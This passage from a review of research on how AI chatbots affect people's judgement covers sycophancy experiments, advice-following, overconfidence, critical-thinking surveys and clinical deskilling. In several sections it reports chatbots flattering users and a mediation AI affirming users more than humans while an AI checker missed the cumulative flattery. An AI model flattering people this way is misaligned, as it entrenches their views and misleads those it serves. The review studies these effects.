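The labels may still have a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. On people's belief that they were right, the two flattery warnings did not meet that standard, because they could plausibly have produced improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The gap between flattery and criticism in Cheng's live chats was about 0.6, roughly calculated from the published figures, so even an improvement of 0.20 would undo only about a third of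 it.

Letting people choose a less flattering AI doesn't solve the problem either. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

Honesty may therefore hurt companies that rely on users' ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering one 4.47. But they exchanged about as many messages with each, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean people will leave.

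Another approach is to have one AI check another's replies. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares people for mediation. It affirmed users nearly twice as often as human mediators did (36.6% against 18.9%), and this was associated with users becoming more entrenched. Each message could seem reasonable to the checking AI even when the conversation as a whole was too flattering. After the designers strengthened the checks, the checker intervened in 22.2% of messages. This figure only describes the AI's replies, and users may still have been just as entrenched.

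Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest replies that include several perspectives, or that ask questions before approving, but they didn't test either. The best evidence for arguing the other side comes from Hruschka and Appel's study of political conversations, where a chatbot that argued the other side while acknowledging people's points increased their humility about the subject. A version for personal conflicts would need its own long trial.

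### Whether people follow personal advice

Flattery matters more if people act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later.

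| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being straight after the conversation | Slightly lower than the hobby group | – |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No clear difference | – |

The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers. Since 59.5% said they had followed a tip about a hobby, the result suggests that people readily say yes to this question. When the AI had details about the person, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't.

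Luettgau and colleagues worry that people didn't adjust to the stakes, because more than 60% followed advice even when it was highly consequential. This would be poor judgement only if the advice was poor. The researchers found potentially harmful advice in just 0.09% of the AI's messages, and a filter removed those messages before anyone saw them. The study would have needed to include some bad advice to test whether people follow advice wisely.

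People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests they don't only want to hear their own opinion. But an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following advice more often. Both findings are correlations, and people who like flattery may steer the conversation toward it.

The study didn't compare AI advice with advice from a friend or counsellor, so it can't show which is better. It also didn't test whether people handled their next problem any better.

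### Inconsistent moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, but that its advice still shifted people's judgements. This happened even when people knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" moral judgement, a strong claim to base on an experiment with one early chatbot. The experiment does show that people can absorb a moral opinion without noticing, which makes the influence hard for them to question.

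*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) later found limits to this influence. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, but it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more easily swayed by both ChatGPT and experts, whether or not they trusted AI. These people may simply have been handing over the decision, though fear of being wrong can look like humility.

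People also pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This partly answers the worry that people will defer to a machine's moral advice without understanding it. But a chatbot can usually produce a good-sounding justification for either side, so rejecting bad arguments protects people less than it seems to.

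### Guessing one's own score

People who use AI also need to know how well they are doing. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had Americans solve 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test, then guess how many they had got right. The researchers later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

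In the first experiment, which took about 42 minutes, all 246 participants had to consult GPT-4o on every problem. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people from an older study who worked alone and averaged 9.5. In the second experiment, the researchers included a group without AI and offered extra pay for accurate guesses.

| Group | People | Correct out of 20 | Own guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
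| First experiment, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised scores by about three and a half points, and people with AI overestimated their scores by about as much. But in the second experiment, people without AI were just as overconfident. The published title is therefore fair, since AI improved people's answers but not their self-knowledge. The results don't show that AI made their self-knowledge worse. The first experiment suggested that it did, probably because its comparison group came from a different study.

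People who used AI seem to have overrated the AI itself. In the first experiment, they guessed that GPT-4o would solve 17.7 problems alone, but it averaged 13.7. Many had pasted in the questions and accepted the answers, so their guesses about their own scores depended largely on how well they thought GPT-4o had done.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes the researcher Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, and people who overrate their logic may overrate their knowledge of AI too.

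People can also underestimate how well they will do, with or without AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and all five groups did better on average than they had expected. The average underestimate was 0.53 of a question for those who had used an ordinary AI and 0.93 for those who had used none, but the differences between groups were not significant. Whether people are overconfident or underconfident probably depends more on the task than on AI.

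Fernandes suggests that AI could ask users to explain their reasoning, so that they notice what they don't understand. Her experiments didn't test this.

### Newer models

Nearly all of these experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model's age matters less in the flattery experiments, because the researchers instructed the model to flatter people. Newer models may flatter less often, but there is little reason to think their flattery would have less effect.

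Direct comparisons are scarce. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which reports two studies with 210 participants in total, experts compared AI advice with popular replies on Reddit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. This suggests that a company can reduce flattery and end up with advice that experts like less, although GPT-5 is now an old model too. Newer models can still be generous with praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* opens with Google's Gemini 3 Pro calling the idea for a paper on that subject "strong, timely, and high-impact", though the praise may have been deserved.

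Better models would change the results of the logic experiments more. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20 problems. Someone who copied its answers and guessed that they got 17 right, the participants' average guess, would be underestimating their score, though they would know no more about their own reasoning than the participants did.

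## Surveys and records of everyday AI use

In most experiments so far, people used AI for minutes or weeks, on tasks that researchers chose. To learn about people who have used it for years, for whatever they like, researchers have to rely on surveys and records. These capture real habits, but people decide how much to use AI, which makes it much harder to tell what the AI caused.

### A widely cited survey

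*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. People who used AI tools more reported less critical thinking. One table gives the correlation as −0.49 and another as −0.68, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The first figure would account for 24% of the variation in scores and the second for 46%.

According to the paper, its questionnaire drew on the Halpern test, but the printed version contains none of that test's everyday problems. The questionnaire measures critical thinking with eight self-ratings, such as "How often do you critically evaluate the sources of information you encounter?" Careful thinkers may rate themselves too low, a problem shared by humility questionnaires. Four of the eight questions ask how people treat information from AI, so someone who hardly uses AI has little basis for answering them.

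The sample was also unusual because almost half the participants had a doctorate. The paper quotes two high-school graduates from its interviews, but its breakdown of the sample lists nobody with that level of education.

Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one, and states that the conclusions are unaffected. The new table covers how often people do things that require deep thought, and the table that was duplicated covers critical thinking scores, but both still give the same figures for education. Those figures imply that education explains about 86% of the differences in how often people do such things, while another test in the same paper implies about 2%.

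UMPI's *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a university teaching centre's summary of a blogger's critique, also objects to the self-ratings and the sample, and adds that questions meant to measure different things overlap. Gerlich's figures support the point about overlap. In one table, AI use and cognitive offloading correlate at 0.89, so the questions about them may measure nearly the same thing. The summary also repeats the blogger's suspicion that AI wrote Gerlich's paper. The errors don't prove that, since people make such mistakes too, but they make the survey weak evidence even for a correlation.

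### Surveys of workers and students

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in a range of professional jobs, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Their effort also shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer to their needs.

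People can put less effort into a task without becoming worse thinkers. A manager who lets a chatbot tidy a routine email has probably lost nothing. One of the researchers said in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes, which could be a sensible use of their time.

Lee and colleagues still see a reason to worry, based on older research on automation. If a machine does the routine work and leaves people only the exceptions, they get no routine practice to prepare them for those exceptions. If Nadia let a chatbot word her reply to every small family disagreement, she would have less practice to draw on when her brother asked for $4,000.

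The survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, and people can be badly wrong about how AI affects them. Undark describes a small randomised trial in which software developers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students one standard deviation above average in AI use rated themselves lower on three habits:

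- reflecting on their own understanding, by 0.66 standard deviations
- critical thinking, by 0.41
- wanting to understand why things work, by 0.21

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and, through that use, reported less of all three habits. Teachers might expect these students to handle AI best. The pattern was similar for newer and older students, and for those with more and less experience of AI.

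Some of the printed figures are wrong. The estimate of −0.21 has a range of 0.09 to 0.34, apparently because two minus signs are missing. Another estimate, −0.39, falls outside its range of −0.54 to −0.45, which a missing sign can't explain.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which they hand work to AI, become less able to do it, and so need AI more. But each student filled in a questionnaire only once, so the study can't show a cycle. They acknowledge that they report associations, not causes.

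For *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and tested their reasoning with seven short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On average, participants solved just under five of the seven problems.

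Participants who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36). This links scores to a perceived loss of patience, not to the amount of AI use. With only 22 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.68 and +0.07. The bat-and-ball problem is famous, so some participants may have remembered the answer.

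### How the same correlation can arise if AI does no harm

Suppose AI doesn't affect anyone's reasoning, but people who find reasoning hard are more likely to use it. Imagine 100 strong reasoners who each score 8 out of 10 on a test, and 100 weak reasoners who each score 4.

| | Use AI daily | Don't use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoners (score 8) | 30 people | 70 people |
| Weak reasoners (score 4) | 70 people | 30 people |
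| Average score | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Daily users score 1.6 points lower, and the correlation between AI use and reasoning is −0.40. That is almost the same as the correlation Choudhuri and colleagues found for critical thinking, even though AI use had no effect on reasoning in this example. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect, weaker reasoning, is really the cause.

A third factor could also produce the correlation. A student with a part-time job and three deadlines may use AI to keep up and also have no time to reflect. Gerlich's younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but they also differed from older participants in many other ways. Researchers can adjust for age or education, but not for factors they didn't measure.

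Both surveys of AI use and critical thinking try to go further with a mediation model, a statistical method that splits a correlation into steps. In the students' case, the proposed chain is that trust in AI leads to more use, which leads to less critical thinking. The first link is 0.64 and the second is −0.41. Multiplying them gives the "indirect effect" of trust on critical thinking:

0.64 × −0.41 = −0.26

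The chain could also run the other way. Students who think less critically may use AI more, and heavy use may make them trust it. The links are the same size, so the product is again −0.26. The questionnaire answers fit both explanations equally well, and the researchers chose the direction of causation themselves.

Gerlich's model has the same problem. It attributes −0.25 of a total effect of −0.42 to cognitive offloading, but this doesn't show that AI does harm through offloading, because people who dislike working things out may both offload more and use more AI.

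### Following the same people over time

Testing the same people repeatedly would help. In the invented example, the weak reasoners who use AI would still score 4 a year later. If AI were harmful, they would instead fall behind the weak reasoners who don't use it. This wouldn't be as good as a randomised trial, because something else might have changed in the users' lives, but it would show whether the AI use came before any decline.

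Such studies are scarce. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 studies that tested people or collected data on them, found in a search that ended in August 2025. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Studies that followed people over time were much more common for older technologies.

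Repeating a survey can't show how individuals change if it questions different people each time. Undark describes an IBM study that questioned 216 employees of a large technology company in 2023 and 107 a year later. Use of AI at work rose from 25% to 35%, and some employees worried about keeping up their skills. But the second group was made up of different people recruited in a similar way, so the study can't show whether anyone's skills declined.

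Research on older technologies gives some idea of what to expect. Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harms, yet report that fears of "digital dementia" were greatly overstated. When researchers pooled studies of the well-known claim that having a smartphone nearby, even unused, reduces people's mental capacity, the effect was often indistinguishable from zero. Studies of young children found that more screen time predicted later attention problems, but attention problems may also lead to more screen time, since parents may give a restless child a screen more often.

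AI may still turn out differently, because a phone on the table doesn't offer to make its owner's decisions.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Hospital records avoid the problem of self-reports. In the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that doctors working without AI detected fewer adenomas, or precancerous growths, after their clinics introduced it. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen during an examination.

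*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors in four Polish centres found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

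These doctors already had the skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, and most of them got worse.

The main objection to this before-and-after design is that something else, such as the mix of patients or the season, may have changed between the two periods. The result held when the researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could adjust only for what was recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

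The researchers were surprised that detection fell further in centres that had started with higher rates. That may be partly chance, because unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average. This could explain why detection fell more in some centres than in others, but not why the average rate fell.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger design. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (polyps are growths in the bowel, including adenomas).

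| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse, which is about what we would expect by chance.

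The Norwegian study was large enough to provide evidence against a big lasting loss. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a smaller loss is still possible.

The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite research in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also analyzing the screen. A doctor who searches less carefully because AI usually helps has picked up a habit, and she may drop it once the AI is permanently removed.

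The difference could have other explanations. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on, and some found its alerts disturbing. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning. They did their final examinations about 17 months after their early ones, on average, and the extra practice could have hidden some harm. Several of them also did very few examinations in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, without random assignment.

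Trainees might benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

These findings are all about noticing something on a screen, where a laboratory can usually confirm who was right. They are still the best evidence from ordinary work that people can become less attentive when they expect a machine to help. Someone who expects a chatbot to point out her brother's side of a quarrel may also stop looking for it herself, but nobody has tested this with comparable records.

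### What records of conversations show

AI companies hold enormous records of what people ask chatbots. According to Undark, Anthropic analysed a million anonymised conversations between university students and its chatbot Claude, and found that students used it mainly for higher-order tasks such as creating and analysing. This could be worrying, because these are the kinds of thinking universities most want students to practise.

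But a conversation doesn't show what the student did before or after it. A student who asks an AI to analyse an argument may have skipped the reading, or she may have written her own analysis and want to compare. If Nadia typed "Should I lend my brother the money?", the record would look the same whether she had thought about it for a week or not at all. Lee and colleagues make a related point about finished work. Someone who uses an AI's answer unchanged may have examined it carefully and decided it was good.

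Conversation records are therefore better at showing which tasks people give to AI than which abilities they lose. Linking these records to independent tests, as Fan proposes, would help to measure any loss.

### Whether people choose to be questioned

Records can also show whether people keep using a tutor when they don't have to. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) examined the use of AI tutors in real courses at several institutions. In science and technology courses, shallow use often accompanied routine coursework and ended after a single session. In other subjects, shallow use accompanied exam preparation more often and was more likely to continue over several sessions. The paper suggests that weekly problems with definite answers encourage students to use the tutor briefly to finish a task.

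This fits what happened in the trials. Pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored Khanmigo when they made mistakes, and about a third of the people BIT required to answer a chatbot's questions failed to finish attentively. In one experiment on flattery, just over half of the participants preferred the AI that flattered them when given a free choice. Many people seem to find being questioned tiresome, at least on subjects they didn't choose.

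Choudhuri and colleagues attribute this to students' incentives rather than to laziness. Students get marks for finished work and lose almost nothing, in the short term, by not understanding it, so it is reasonable for them to use whichever tool finishes the work fastest. Telling students about the risks may not change this, since those with more experience of AI reported the same pattern as everyone else.

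A tutor can therefore succeed in a trial and fail in ordinary use. In the Turkish trial, students worked with their assigned tutor in class, with a teacher present. At home, a student who tires of hints can open another chatbot in seconds. Suppose that a questioning tutor improves judgement by 0.3 standard deviations in people who keep using it, and that everyone else leaves for an answering assistant that lowers theirs by 0.1. These invented figures give the following averages, compared with having no AI:

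| Share who stay with the tutor | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|
| 100% | +0.30 |
| 50% | +0.10 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 15% | −0.04 |

The tutor is equally good in every row. Offering it could still be worthwhile in the bottom row if people would otherwise use the answering assistant, because the 15% who stay with it are better off. But if a school expected its pupils to gain 0.3, the result would fall far short.

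People who keep using the tutor are probably more patient and reflective than those who leave, and would have scored higher even without it. This is the same self-selection problem as in the surveys, but here, looking only at the people who stay makes the AI look better than it is.

Teachers can make leaving less attractive. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest letting students write a program with AI, then having them find and fix its faults without AI in a supervised class. A student who had copied the program without understanding it would get stuck straight away. Adults making private decisions have no such class and may never discover what they failed to understand.

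But people have other reasons to think. The workers in Lee's survey said they thought critically to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. Nine of the 22 people whom Bari and colleagues interviewed said they tried to solve a difficult problem themselves before turning to AI, and only three said they asked it immediately. Nadia may put up with a tutor's questions about $4,000 even if she wouldn't about a routine email. However, the workers also gave time pressure as a reason for not thinking critically, and Nadia will have little time if the landlord wants his money by Friday.
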